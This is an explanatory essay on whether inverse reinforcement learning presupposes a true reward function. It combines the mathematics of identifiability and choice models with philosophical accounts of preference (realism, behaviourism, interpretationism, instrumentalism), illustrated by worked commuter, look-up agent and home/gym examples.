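# Does inverse reinforcement learning presuppose a true reward function?

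## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and why a true reward is in question

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an area of machine learning that works out an agent's objective from its behaviour. The agent, or demonstrator, may be a person driving a car, a foraging bee or another computer program. An IRL algorithm takes a record of what the demonstrator did and returns a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The numbers are chosen so that pursuing high ones would explain the recorded behaviour. Papers in the field usually describe this as recovering the demonstrator's "true" reward. Whether there is anything to recover is less clear than the phrase suggests, because on one long-established view an agent's utility is nothing more than the choices it makes and would make.

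The problem predates the term "inverse reinforcement learning". Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of the cost function it minimises. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that economists and computer scientists working on the subject have since arrived at much the same mathematics.

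### From reward to behaviour and back

IRL inverts an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so the ordinary problem has to come first. Its usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states $S$; a set of actions $A$; a transition law $T(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$; a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less; and a reward function $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In the forward problem someone supplies all five parts and looks for the policy with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards,

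$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The standard solution goes through a quantity called the Q-value, which is the reward for an action now plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

Suppose a commuter can drive to work by motorway or by a hill road. The motorway gets her there early with probability 0.8 and late with probability 0.2, while the hill road always gets her there on time. Arriving early is worth 10 to her, on time 6 and late 0, and the view from the hill road is worth 1. Arrival comes one step later, with a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$. The motorway then has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2, and the hill road has 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4.

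What she does with those values depends on the behavioural model, the assumed rule by which a reward function produces a policy. Under optimal choice she only ever takes an action with the highest Q-value:

$$\pi(a\mid s)>0 \quad\text{only if}\quad a\in\arg\max_{a'}Q^*(s,a').$$

So she takes the motorway every day. Under Boltzmann choice, also called noisily optimal choice, better actions are merely more likely:

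$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\left(Q^*(s,a)/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(Q^*(s,a')/\lambda\right)}.$$

$\lambda$ sets the amount of noise. With $\lambda=1$ she takes the motorway on about 69% of mornings, with $\lambda=0.1$ on almost all of them, and with $\lambda=10$ on 52%, which is close to chance. A popular variant keeps this formula but changes the Q-values by giving the demonstrator an "entropy" bonus for randomising, now and in the future. The two versions agree for the commuter because she has nothing left to decide once she has set out.

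The noise can be interpreted in at least two ways. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the bonus lets an algorithm treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. The economists whom Rawat and Rust survey get the same kind of formula from a demonstrator who makes no mistakes but responds to circumstances that the observer doesn't see. On the mornings when the commuter takes the hill road, she may be making a mistake, or she may have a friend to drop off. Both explanations give the same percentages, but they imply different things about what she wanted on those mornings.

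In the inverse problem, the observer knows the states, actions, transition law and discount factor, and watches the demonstrator act, but does not know the reward. Cao and colleagues note that if every state keeps recurring, the observed frequency of each action in each state converges on the policy as the record grows. Unlimited observation in one environment therefore reveals only the policy, and the hard part is inferring the reward from it. An observer who sees the commuter take the motorway 69% of the time, and who assumes $\lambda=1$, can calculate that the two routes differ in Q-value by $\ln(0.69/0.31)\approx 0.8$. The observer still cannot tell which reward produced this difference, because a commuter who cares nothing for the view and values an on-time arrival at 7.11 would behave in the same way.

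### Two reasons to want the reward

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) offers two uses for a solution. One is to find out what reward function a natural system is optimising. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples, citing Ng and Russell's introduction. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) traces the same idea to Russell's first presentation of the problem, where the method was attractive because models of human and animal behaviour are hard to specify by hand. This use requires the inferred reward to match a fact about the demonstrator. If a biologist concludes that bees trade nectar against distance at a certain rate, but nothing about bees corresponds to that rate, the conclusion is false even if it fits their flight paths well.

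Their other use was apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill from an expert's demonstrations and the reward is a means to that end. Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), quotes Ng and Russell's reason for preferring a reward to a policy: it is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A reward can define a task without describing anyone's mind. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), state that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, yet the policy it produces performs close to the expert's.

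Abbeel and Ng measure performance by the expert's unknown reward, but their guarantee does not seem to require that the expert have one. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ might record speed or distance to the kerb and $\theta$ holds the weights. The value of a policy is then $\theta\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of each feature. If the learner's totals match the expert's, the two policies have equal value for every $\theta$. The guarantee therefore holds whatever the expert's weights are, and even if the expert has none. It does make an assumption about the task, which is that the right standard of success is some weighting of those features.

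Rawat and Rust describe a very large application of the same kind, a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. We can call that a success without believing that drivers have those 360 million parameters in their heads.

Cao and colleagues, invoking the economist Robert Lucas, argue that finding some reward that fits is often not enough, because only the specific reward gives valid predictions once the environment changes. Suppose that a tunnel replaces the commuter's hill road, just as punctual but with no view. The commuter who liked the view now takes the motorway on 86% of mornings, while the one who never cared about it still takes it on 69%. An observer who inferred the wrong reward would mispredict how often the commuter uses the tunnel. So the engineer, too, sometimes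 needs more than a summary of past behaviour, namely a correct account of what the demonstrator would choose elsewhere. But it is not obvious that this amounts to a hidden fact beyond the choices themselves. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) distinguishes apprenticeship from situations where knowing the rewards is "a goal by itself", such as eliciting someone's preferences, and the status of the true reward matters most in those situations.

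### What authors mean by "true reward"

The question is hard partly because "true reward" can mean at least three different things. Sometimes the demonstrator is a simulation, and the true reward is whatever the experimenters programmed into it. In one of Ng and Russell's test cases, as The Gradient notes, only a single state carries any reward. This kind of true reward clearly exists, because the experimenters chose it, and they can compare the algorithm's answer with it.

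When the demonstrator is a person, "true reward" tends to mean what the person wants, a hidden psychological state distinct from what they do. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, use both this sense and the simulation sense within a page or two. Their formal problem is to infer a reward from a policy that "has been computed from" it, which is literally true of a simulation. They also hope that IRL might eventually learn representations of human preferences from raw observations of behaviour. They are aware of the gap between the two, and cite work that found observable differences between human data and data synthesised under the standard behavioural models.

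The remaining sense of "true reward" is statistical. *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014) estimates the unknown reward function from behaviour by choosing the reward that makes the observed actions most probable. Gleave and Toyer likewise speak of an estimate of the demonstrator's "true reward parameters". In statistics, a true parameter is the value that generated the data, assuming the model is correct. If the model is incorrect, the estimate will typically still converge, as data accumulate, to the value whose predictions come closest to the observed frequencies. The estimate can therefore be stable and precise even if nothing in the demonstrator corresponds to it.

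Evidence for one sense of "true reward" doesn't necessarily support another. If an algorithm reliably recovers a reward that its designers built into a test, that shows it can recover such a reward, but gives no reason to think that people have one.

### The argument that there is nothing to recover

The case against the usual aim of IRL can be set out in steps:

1. IRL aims to recover the demonstrator's true reward.
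2. Recovery needs a fact to recover, namely a fact about which reward function the demonstrator has.
3. If an agent's utility reduces to its behaviour, there is no further fact of that kind.
4. An agent's utility does reduce to its behaviour.
5. So the aim of recovering the true reward is ill-posed.

Step 4 is behaviourism about reward, the view that facts about reward are just facts about actual or possible choices. Realists reject it because they think a reward is a real state of the demonstrator that helps cause its choices. There are also positions in between. One could object to Step 1 that apprenticeship learning never had this aim.

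There is also a gap between steps 2 and 3, even if we grant everything else. Step 2 requires a fact, but step 3 removes only a *further* fact, one beyond behaviour. Reducing the temperature of a gas to the motion of its molecules doesn't stop thermometers from measuring it. Similarly, a behaviourist can say that there is a fact about what the commuter would do if the tunnel opened, and that an observer who has only watched her on the old roads does not yet know it. Inferring her possible choices from her actual ones is a real inference with a right answer. The argument has force against someone who wants the reward to be something more, such as what explains her choices, or what settles which of two reward functions is hers when both would lead to the same choices in every possible situation.

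### Existence, uniqueness and stability

"Ill-posed" also has a technical meaning, which helps separate several worries that are often raised together. Early in the twentieth century, the mathematician Jacques Hadamard defined a problem as well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and varies continuously with the data.

Mathematically, a reward function that fits the demonstrator's behaviour almost always exists. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. *Offline Inverse RL* notes that at least one reward can always be found that makes an observed expert optimal, and it therefore takes the whole set of feasible rewards as its target. With an entropy bonus, a theorem of Cao and colleagues implies that the reward $r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$ exactly reproduces any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some chance. By this standard, even a machine that picks its moves from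 a table of random digits has a reward function. Realists and behaviourists can therefore agree that a fitting reward exists, but they disagree about whether one of the fitting rewards should count as the demonstrator's own.

Uniqueness, or identifiability, is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one reward function or one class of them. IRL researchers call the problem ill-posed because uniqueness fails. Ng and Russell used the term "degeneracy" for the fact that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. Assuming Boltzmann choice narrows that set but still leaves more than one reward function.

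Stability concerns how much the answer changes when the inputs change slightly. Suppose the commuter takes the hill road one morning in a thousand. With $\lambda=1$, the implied gap in Q-value is about 6.9. If the true frequency is one morning in ten thousand, the gap is 9.2, although the two policies differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The inferred gap still varies continuously with the frequency, but very steeply. Hadamard's condition covers only the data, but in IRL the assumed behavioural model is also an input, so the same question applies to errors in the model. Skalse and Abate find that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, which researchers often pick somewhat arbitrarily.

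These conditions can fail separately. A simulated demonstrator has a true reward, written in its source code, but many other rewards would have produced the same policy. Ng and Russell restored a definite answer by adding their own preferences for rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives and for rewards that are small and mostly zero. Those rules would pick out a reward for the random-digit machine too, so a unique answer does not establish that the demonstrator has a reward.

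Even if no data could tell these rewards apart, there may still be a fact about which one the demonstrator has. Concluding that there is no such fact requires the further premise that rewards which no choice could distinguish are the same reward. Behaviourists accept this premise, but it is most or all of behaviourism, so the non-uniqueness results cannot serve as independent evidence for behaviourism.

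## Four accounts of what a reward function describes

Suppose an observer knows what the commuter would do on any road network, and has a reward function that reproduces all of it. Realists about reward hold that the function describes a state inside her that produces her choices. Behaviourists hold that it describes only the choices, and interpretationists that it describes the best way of making sense of them. Instrumentalists treat it as a calculating device that describes nothing about her. Most of the arguments come from the philosophy of economics, where the status of preferences and utilities has been disputed since the 1930s.

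### What a representation theorem proves

People who say that a consistent chooser must have a utility function usually have in mind a theorem from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). It concerns preferences between lotteries, each of which gives probabilities to a set of outcomes. In its modern form the theorem has four assumptions:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two lotteries.
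- **Transitivity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them she prefers.

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, illustrates independence with a person who prefers coffee to tea. She must also prefer a coin toss that gives her coffee on heads and nothing on tails to the same toss with tea in place of coffee.

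If an agent's preferences meet these conditions, there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that

$$L\succeq L' \iff \sum_x p_L(x)\,u(x)\ \ge\ \sum_x p_{L'}(x)\,u(x),$$

where $L\succeq L'$ means that she likes $L$ at least as much as $L'$. The function is unique up to positive scaling and shift, so the only other functions that work have the form $au+b$ with $a>0$.

We can construct a utility function for the commuter by assigning 0 to arriving late and 10 to arriving early. We then find the gamble between the two that she considers exactly as good as being on time for certain. If that gamble gives her a 60% chance of being early, being on time must have utility 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Assigning 5 and 25 instead would give being on time a utility of 17 and predict the same choices.

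This construction doesn't require her to store the numbers or calculate with them. Another commuter might store 1,024 for early, 64 for on time and 1 for late, and rank gambles by raising each number to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. The 60% gamble comes to $1024^{0.6}\times 1^{0.4}=64$, the same as being on time. Her stored numbers are 2 raised to the powers 10, 6 and 0, so she ranks every gamble as the first commuter does. The theorem gives both women the same utility function, although the second never computes an expected value. A third commuter might store no numbers, only a long list of answers about which gambles she prefers.

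The economist Ken Binmore, quoted in Vredenburgh's *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (2023), calls it the "Causal Utility Fallacy" to think that an agent, Pandora, chooses *b* over *a* because *b* has more utility for her. On his view, the economist gives *b* the higher number because Pandora chooses it. The theorem doesn't show that Binmore is right about Pandora. She may well have a state that works like a utility function and causes her choices, but it would take another argument to establish that she does.

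### Realism: reward as an unobservable cause

Realists hold that a demonstrator's reward is one of the real causes of its choices. Dietrich and List defend the corresponding view of preferences and beliefs in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), where they regard these mental states as no less real than electrons and electromagnetic fields.

Dietrich and List's argument depends on what a theory commits its users to. They count something as a commitment if it appears in every admissible model of the theory, meaning every possible world that makes the theory true on its intended reading. In this sense, physicists who accepted the standard theory of particles were committed to the Higgs boson before anyone detected one. The argument has three premises. First, the best theories of choice commit their users to functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs. Second, in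 any normal science, people should provisionally take the commitments of the best theory to be real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theory. Third, economics is a normal science. Dietrich and List conclude that economists should provisionally treat preferences and beliefs as real.

This doesn't require any evidence beyond choices. Choices could be the only evidence for preferences and still be distinct from them, just as the pots archaeologists dig up are evidence of how people lived.

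Dietrich and List use an example from Amartya Sen to show that the difference matters in practice. A dinner guest who is offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When only the medium and the small are left, the guest takes the small one. No single ranking of the apples by size explains both choices. The guest may be following a norm of politeness, or may have a complicated preference that ranks each apple together with the menu it came from. Both hypotheses fit the choices, but the guest would be thinking differently under each, and so would give a different honest answer if asked and might behave differently on other occasions. An IRL algorithm that treated the menu as part of the state would fit the complicated preference easily, but its success would not be evidence against the politeness hypothesis.

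A realist of this kind isn't predicting that neuroscience will replace mental states in explanations of behaviour. Dietrich and List separately reject the view that it should. They accept that physical facts determine mental ones, but deny that the best explanation must therefore be physical. Their example is a cat that appears in the kitchen while its owner prepares food. The explanation is that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. If it then smells food in the living room, the same explanation predicts that it will go there, whereas a neuron-by-neuron account would be harder to revise. They also draw on an older argument, from Jerry Fodor and Hilary Putnam, that the relation between brain states and mental states is too complicated for one to be reduced to the other.

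So failing to find a single "reward centre" in a brain or neural network would not refute realism about reward, because the state that causes the choices could involve most of the system. Evidence from inside the system would still bear on whether such a state exists.

This argument for preferences supports the rewards in IRL less well than it might appear to. It supports the reality of whatever states the best theory of choice turns out to need, and a reward function may not be among them. Dietrich and List deny that the best theory must describe agents as maximising a single objective. They mention Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing and Gerd Gigerenzer's fast and frugal heuristics as serious competitors, and leave the matter to empirical research. Their second premise also makes an exception for theories that people have independent reasons to doubt, and the mismatch between human data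 and the standard behavioural models is one such reason.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma raises another objection, which Beck discusses. Suppose someone drinks coffee on most days because she likes the taste, but has tea before an important meeting to calm her nerves. A consistent preference ordering would have to rank options such as coffee on a relaxed day and tea before a meeting, covering every circumstance that could affect her. Ordinary desires are much coarser than this. On a relaxed day, the woman has coffee without thinking about meetings. Thoma sees little evidence that, before choosing, people form attitudes detailed enough for such an ordering.

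Beck replies that the preference can be the whole mechanism that leads to coffee on some days and tea on others, even if she is conscious of only part of it. This is functionalism, which identifies a mental state by its causal role rather than by what it is made of. I think the reply saves realism but makes it a weaker claim, because almost anything that chooses has a mechanism that produces all its choices.

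### Behaviourism: reward as a pattern in choices

Behaviourism, which reduces reward to choices, entered economics through Paul Samuelson. In 1938 he tried to rid consumer theory of utility, which economists then widely regarded as unmeasurable. He replaced it with a condition on purchases, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. The axiom requires that if a shopper buys bundle B when she could have afforded bundle C, she buys C only when she cannot afford B.

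Suppose a loaf of bread costs 1 and a bottle of wine costs 2, and she spends 10 on four loaves and three bottles. She could have bought six loaves and one bottle for 8. Later the price of wine rises to 4, and she spends 10 on six loaves and one bottle. Her two choices are consistent, because the first bundle would now cost 16. If wine had instead fallen to 1, both bundles would cost 7, and choosing the second would violate the axiom.

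Beck recounts that Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the condition in 1950 so that it implied everything ordinary utility theory implies about consumer demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of purchases. The programme began as an attempt to eliminate utility, but it produced methods for deriving utility from choices. Economists now fit a utility function to people's choices from some menus and use it to predict their choices from others. IRL does something very similar.

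Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defend a radical form of the view in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. Dietrich and List attribute three claims to them: that only choices are evidence for economic theories, that a theory's content consists solely of its implications for choice, and that economic theories should represent choice, ideally as maximising some objective. The second claim implies that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Applied to IRL, it implies that two reward functions are the same if no choice could distinguish them.

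Dietrich and List answer that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about, and that something can exist without being observable. Schipper, in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, goes further, arguing that standard economics already has content that no general choice procedure could reveal.

"Choices" is ambiguous here. Behaviourism about actual choices reduces reward to what the agent does during its life. Behaviourism about dispositions also includes what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Clarke gives an exact dispositional definition of preference in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*. An agent weakly prefers $x$ to $y$, in his technical sense, if and only if there is some circumstance in which the agent would choose to receive $x$ for certain when $y$ was also available.

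The two versions disagree about the coffee drinker if she never has an important meeting. A utility function that always puts coffee above tea then fits every choice she ever makes. It is correct on the first version but wrong on the second, because she would choose tea before an important meeting. Beck uses a case like this to argue that preferences are more than patterns in choice, but it only counts against behaviourism about actual choices, since a behaviourist about dispositions can reject the same utility function for the same reason.

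The dispositional version also has difficulty specifying which possible circumstances count. A drug might make Eve choose salad over lobster without showing anything about her present preferences. Clarke excludes circumstances that are too far-fetched, which he defines as those in which her ordinary, commonsense preferences would be different. He acknowledges that this definition therefore can't reduce preference to choice. It doesn't need to for his purposes, because he is defending a claim about what economic models mean, not a theory of the mind. Someone who wants a full reduction needs another way to decide which circumstances count.

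The main attraction of behaviourism is that it requires no assumptions about mechanisms. In Clarke's imaginary example, a soft-drinks company summarises each person's choices between Coke and Pepsi with a single number. It discovers that the skin's electrical response to a sip of Coke predicts that number, so it can test a thousand people cheaply. The skin data are evidence for the model, but the model still describes only what people would choose. If a psychologist objects that people often don't choose what they most desire, the company can reply that it never claimed to measure desire.

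Critics object that a pattern in choices can't explain choices. If it could, they say, "she chose the vegetarian dish because she preferred it" would mean only that she chose it because she chose it. Kate Vredenburgh has given two answers. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2019), she rejects the theory of explanation behind the objection and defends a unificationist one, which holds, roughly, that a good explanation brings many phenomena under a few patterns. In a 2023 paper, she argues that dispositions can be causes.

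Her example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two groups live on a grid, and each resident moves if the share of neighbours from its own group falls below a threshold. If the groups are roughly equal in size and everyone has the same threshold, a threshold below one third leaves a random pattern, while a higher one produces segregation. Changing the threshold changes the outcome, so on a counterfactual theory of causation the disposition to move is a cause of that outcome. Vredenburgh adds that the disposition may be the better explanation when different psychological mechanisms can produce it.

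Another objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking that it is avocado, anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi will mispredict what Sam does next. Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) concedes that economists need to know something about beliefs to describe the options, but argues that preference itself can remain behavioural. The concession matters for IRL because the standard set-up assumes that the demonstrator knows the transition law.

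Beck rejects such defences, but cites only the earlier of Vredenburgh's two papers. On belief, Beck notes that Thoma's rule for describing options includes a feature whenever it would change the agent's choice. Those are exactly the features that the agent's motives respond to, so the rule still relies on motives without naming them.

On causation, Beck asks what would happen if someone interfered with a single choice. A woman who prefers coffee chooses it over tea, and then chooses a lottery for coffee over a lottery for tea. If someone forced her hand towards the tea the first time, whatever made her want coffee would still make her choose the coffee lottery. The two choices go together because they share a cause, not because one causes the other. A behaviourist could answer that changing a disposition means changing the woman, not just moving her hand. Beck responds that this position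 is then hard to distinguish from functionalism.

That seems right but incomplete. A functionalist with a broad view of what counts as the relevant mechanism is also hard to distinguish from a behaviourist about dispositions, because both allow that there is a fact about what the commuter would do if the tunnel opened.

### Interpretationism: reward as the best reading of an agent

According to interpretationism, an agent has whatever reward best makes sense of its behaviour by shared standards of interpretation. David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) and Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) are classic sources for this approach.

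Dennett bases his account on compression. He counts a pattern in some data as real if there is a more efficient way to describe the data than listing them item by item. The description can be imperfect, as long as the gain in efficiency is worth the errors. He imagines a chess-playing computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a simple rule. Someone could predict what the computer will do by calculating every cell, but working out a good chess move and predicting that the computer will make it would take far less computation. For Dennett, beliefs and desires are real because treating something as a rational agent often makes prediction more efficient in this way.

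This deals rather well with the random-digit machine. The logarithmic reward that reproduces its policy contains as many numbers as the policy, so it doesn't shorten the description and gives no reason to think the machine has a goal. By contrast, a reward for a chess program can be a few lines long and still account for millions of moves.

Lewis asks how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out what he believes, desires and means. The answer has to satisfy several principles. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another is charity, which requires that he believe and desire roughly what he ought to, given the life he has had. These principles exclude perverse readings even when they fit his behaviour. For example, the commuter's driving is compatible with her longing to be late and having a fixed false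 belief that the motorway is slow, but nobody would accept that account of her without special evidence.

Interpretationism's weak point is its standards, because two readings might meet them equally well, which seems to leave no fact about which is right. Dennett accepts this consequence. Lewis was more optimistic and thought a tie between two perfect solutions would show that we had not yet found all the constraints.

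It is also unclear whose standards of interpretation these are. What charity requires is fairly clear when we interpret a commuter, but much less clear when we interpret a bee. In IRL, the rules for choosing among rewards that fit the behavior, such as Ng and Russell's preference for small and mostly zero rewards, look like standards of interpretation, but it would be odd to say that they help determine what a bee wants.

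This view isn't sharply distinct from realism. Dietrich and List cite Dennett with approval because he too explains behaviour at the level of beliefs and desires. But a realist holds that such an explanation is true because it describes a state that causes the behaviour, while an interpretationist holds that it is true because no rival interpretation does better.

### Instrumentalism: reward as a modelling device

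An instrumentalist treats a reward function as a tool and judges it by its usefulness, not its truth. Clarke draws the distinction this position needs, between believing a model and accepting it. For example, a physicist can use the equation for a ball rolling down a frictionless slope without believing that any slope is frictionless.

Clarke's main example is a consumer called Adam. In the economist's model, Adam has stable preferences and always buys what he most prefers. In fact his preferences vary with his mood, and he compulsively buys kitchenware he has no use for. But the model also exaggerates how much he likes kitchenware, and the two errors roughly cancel, so it gets his monthly purchases about right. Clarke recommends that the economist accept the model as a description of Adam's choices but reject it as a description of his mind. Clarke is not a full instrumentalist, because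 he thinks the model's implications about what Adam would buy are true or false. An instrumentalist doesn't need even that, and can point to the success of systems like the Google Maps route model.

Problems arise when the model's purpose changes. If a doctor cures Adam's compulsion, the model will keep predicting kitchenware, and someone who used it to choose him a present would buy him a saucepan. Dietrich and List quote the decision theorist Peter Wakker, who grants that a model need only match people's choices if the aim is to predict a limited domain fixed in advance. For unforeseen uses, he thinks a model is more likely to work if its processes also match the agent's. An instrumentalist can reply that we can switch to another model when the old one fails, but knowing when to switch takes some idea of why the old one worked.

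### Two agents with the same policy

A simple case separates these accounts. Suppose a world has ten states and two actions, and each action in each state leads to exactly one next state. There are $10^{20}$ possible transition laws. The first agent is a planner. It stores a reward for each of the 20 combinations of state and action, reads a description of the transition law, computes the Q-values and takes the best action. The second agent has a table with a row for every combination of transition law and state, $10^{21}$ rows in all, and each row contains the action that the planner would take. It stores no rewards and computes no values. If both agents use the same discount factor and break ties in the same way, they behave identically in every environment of this kind. The second agent resembles a machine in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which holds intelligent-seeming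 conversations by finding its replies in a vast stored list.

A realist would say that the planner's true reward is the set of 20 numbers in its memory. Changing one of these numbers can alter the planner's actions in many environments at once, as one would expect of a common cause, whereas changing one row of the look-up table alters only one action in one state of one environment. On this view the look-up agent has no true reward, although an IRL algorithm would return the same answer for both agents. The realist rejects step 4 of the opening argument, that utility reduces to behaviour.

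Realists who follow Beck identify a preference with the whole mechanism behind a set of choices. But the entire look-up table is also a mechanism that produces the right choices. To deny that the table amounts to a reward, these realists have to require more than the right outputs, for instance that one state contribute to many different choices.

A behaviourist about dispositions holds that the two agents have the same true reward, which is whatever is common to all the reward functions that reproduce their choices in every environment. Doubling the planner's 20 numbers would change nothing it does, so on this view there is no fact about which scale is the true one. A realist can say there is, because only one set of numbers is in the planner's memory. This behaviourist accepts step 4 but rejects step 3 if it means that there is no fact at all about which reward the demonstrator has. On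 this view, the demonstrator's reward is a fact about what it would choose, and an observer can be wrong about it.

Behaviourism about actual choices has the stranger result that the planner and the look-up agent can have different true rewards if they happen to live in different environments, even though each would have done exactly what the other did in its place. It also leaves no facts about reward for an observer to get right in environments that neither agent ever meets. Of the positions here, it comes closest to accepting the whole argument, because those facts are what would make a recovered reward useful in a new environment.

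Interpretationists disagree about whether the look-up agent has the reward. By Dennett's test, the pattern is as real in the look-up agent as in the planner, because 20 numbers and a short planning program compress $10^{21}$ rows. Both agents then have the reward, which again means rejecting step 3. Lewis lets the interpreter use all the physical facts about Karl, including those about his insides. If the standards of interpretation give weight to how behaviour is produced, the look-up agent may have no reward, in which case step 4 fails instead.

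Instrumentalists reject step 1, the claim that IRL aims to recover a true reward. They hold that neither agent has one. The 20 numbers are a good model of both agents for someone who wants to predict their behavior from outside, but a technician repairing the look-up agent would do better to think about its table.

Real demonstrators can't be look-up agents of this kind, since the table for even this tiny world needs far more rows than a human brain has synapses. A realist can therefore treat sensible behaviour across many new environments as evidence that the demonstrator contains something more compact. This need not be a stored reward, because a collection of habits and rules of thumb could agree with the planner in every environment tested so far and differ from it in the next.

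## What a rational demonstrator's behaviour reveals in one environment

An observer usually has a short record of behaviour and an uncertain theory of how the demonstrator chooses. Suppose instead that the observer knows the policy exactly, along with the transition law, the discount factor and the behavioural model, and that the demonstrator stays in one environment. The observer still can't work out the reward, because exactly one number for each state is missing.

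### Choices reveal differences in value

If we divide the Boltzmann probabilities of two actions in the same state and take logs, everything they share cancels:

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b).$$

A demonstrator with $\lambda=1$ who takes one action with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2 therefore values the first more highly by $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Action values of 1.39 and 0 would produce these probabilities, but so would 101.39 and 100. In 1993, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller used this relation between choice probabilities and differences in value to estimate a decision-maker's utilities without solving the planning problem again for each candidate set of utilities (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, 2026).

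The observer needs to know $\lambda$ because doubling both the rewards and the noise leaves the probabilities unchanged. Van der Laan and colleagues set the noise to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units. The missing level is harder to deal with. To find an action's reward, the observer has to separate it from the future value the action brings, which Cao and colleagues regard as the fundamental challenge of IRL. An observer who knew what every state was worth could subtract the future value and get the reward. But the observer can only learn from choices how actions compare within a state, not what the state itself is worth.

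One way out is to assume that every state is worth nothing. The action values are then just the immediate rewards, which leads back to the perfectly fitting reward of Cao and colleagues, $r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$. This assumption turns out to be consistent. For a demonstrator with an entropy bonus, the value of a state is

$$V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a \exp\left(Q(s,a)/\lambda\right),$$

and if $Q(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the sum is the total probability of all the actions, which is 1. Its logarithm is 0, as assumed. In the example above, the rewards would be about −0.22 for the common action and −1.61 for the rare one. Without an entropy bonus, a state is worth as much as its best action, so the observer also has to subtract the largest log probability in each state. That gives 0 and −1.39, and again every state has value zero.

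This log-policy reward contains no information beyond the policy. It fits a demonstrator who plans years ahead as well as it fits one who never thinks past the next step. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), call it a "myopic" reward for this reason.

### A home and a gym

In a simple example, a woman is always either at home or at the gym, and her discount factor is 0.9. Her reward is 0 for staying at home, −1 for going from home to the gym, 1 for staying at the gym, and 0 for going from the gym to home. Her actions always succeed.

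If she stays at the gym for ever, she gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Setting out from home is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Staying at home for one more step before setting out is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, as is leaving the gym. The gaps between action values are therefore 0.8 at home and 2.8 at the gym. With $\lambda=1$ and no entropy bonus, she sets out from home 69% of the time and stays at the gym 94% of the time.

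Now give each state a number, called its potential: 0 for home and 10 for the gym. Potential shaping adds to each reward the discounted potential of the next state and subtracts the potential of the present one. The four rewards become:

- **Staying at home:** 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0
- **Going to the gym:** −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 8
- **Staying at the gym:** 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0
- **Going home:** 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10

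These rewards seem to describe a different person, who loves setting off for the gym, gets nothing out of being there and hates to leave, but she would behave in exactly the same way. At home, her action values are still 8 and 7.2. At the gym, staying is worth 0 and leaving is worth −10 + 0.9 × 8 = −2.8, so the gap is still 2.8.

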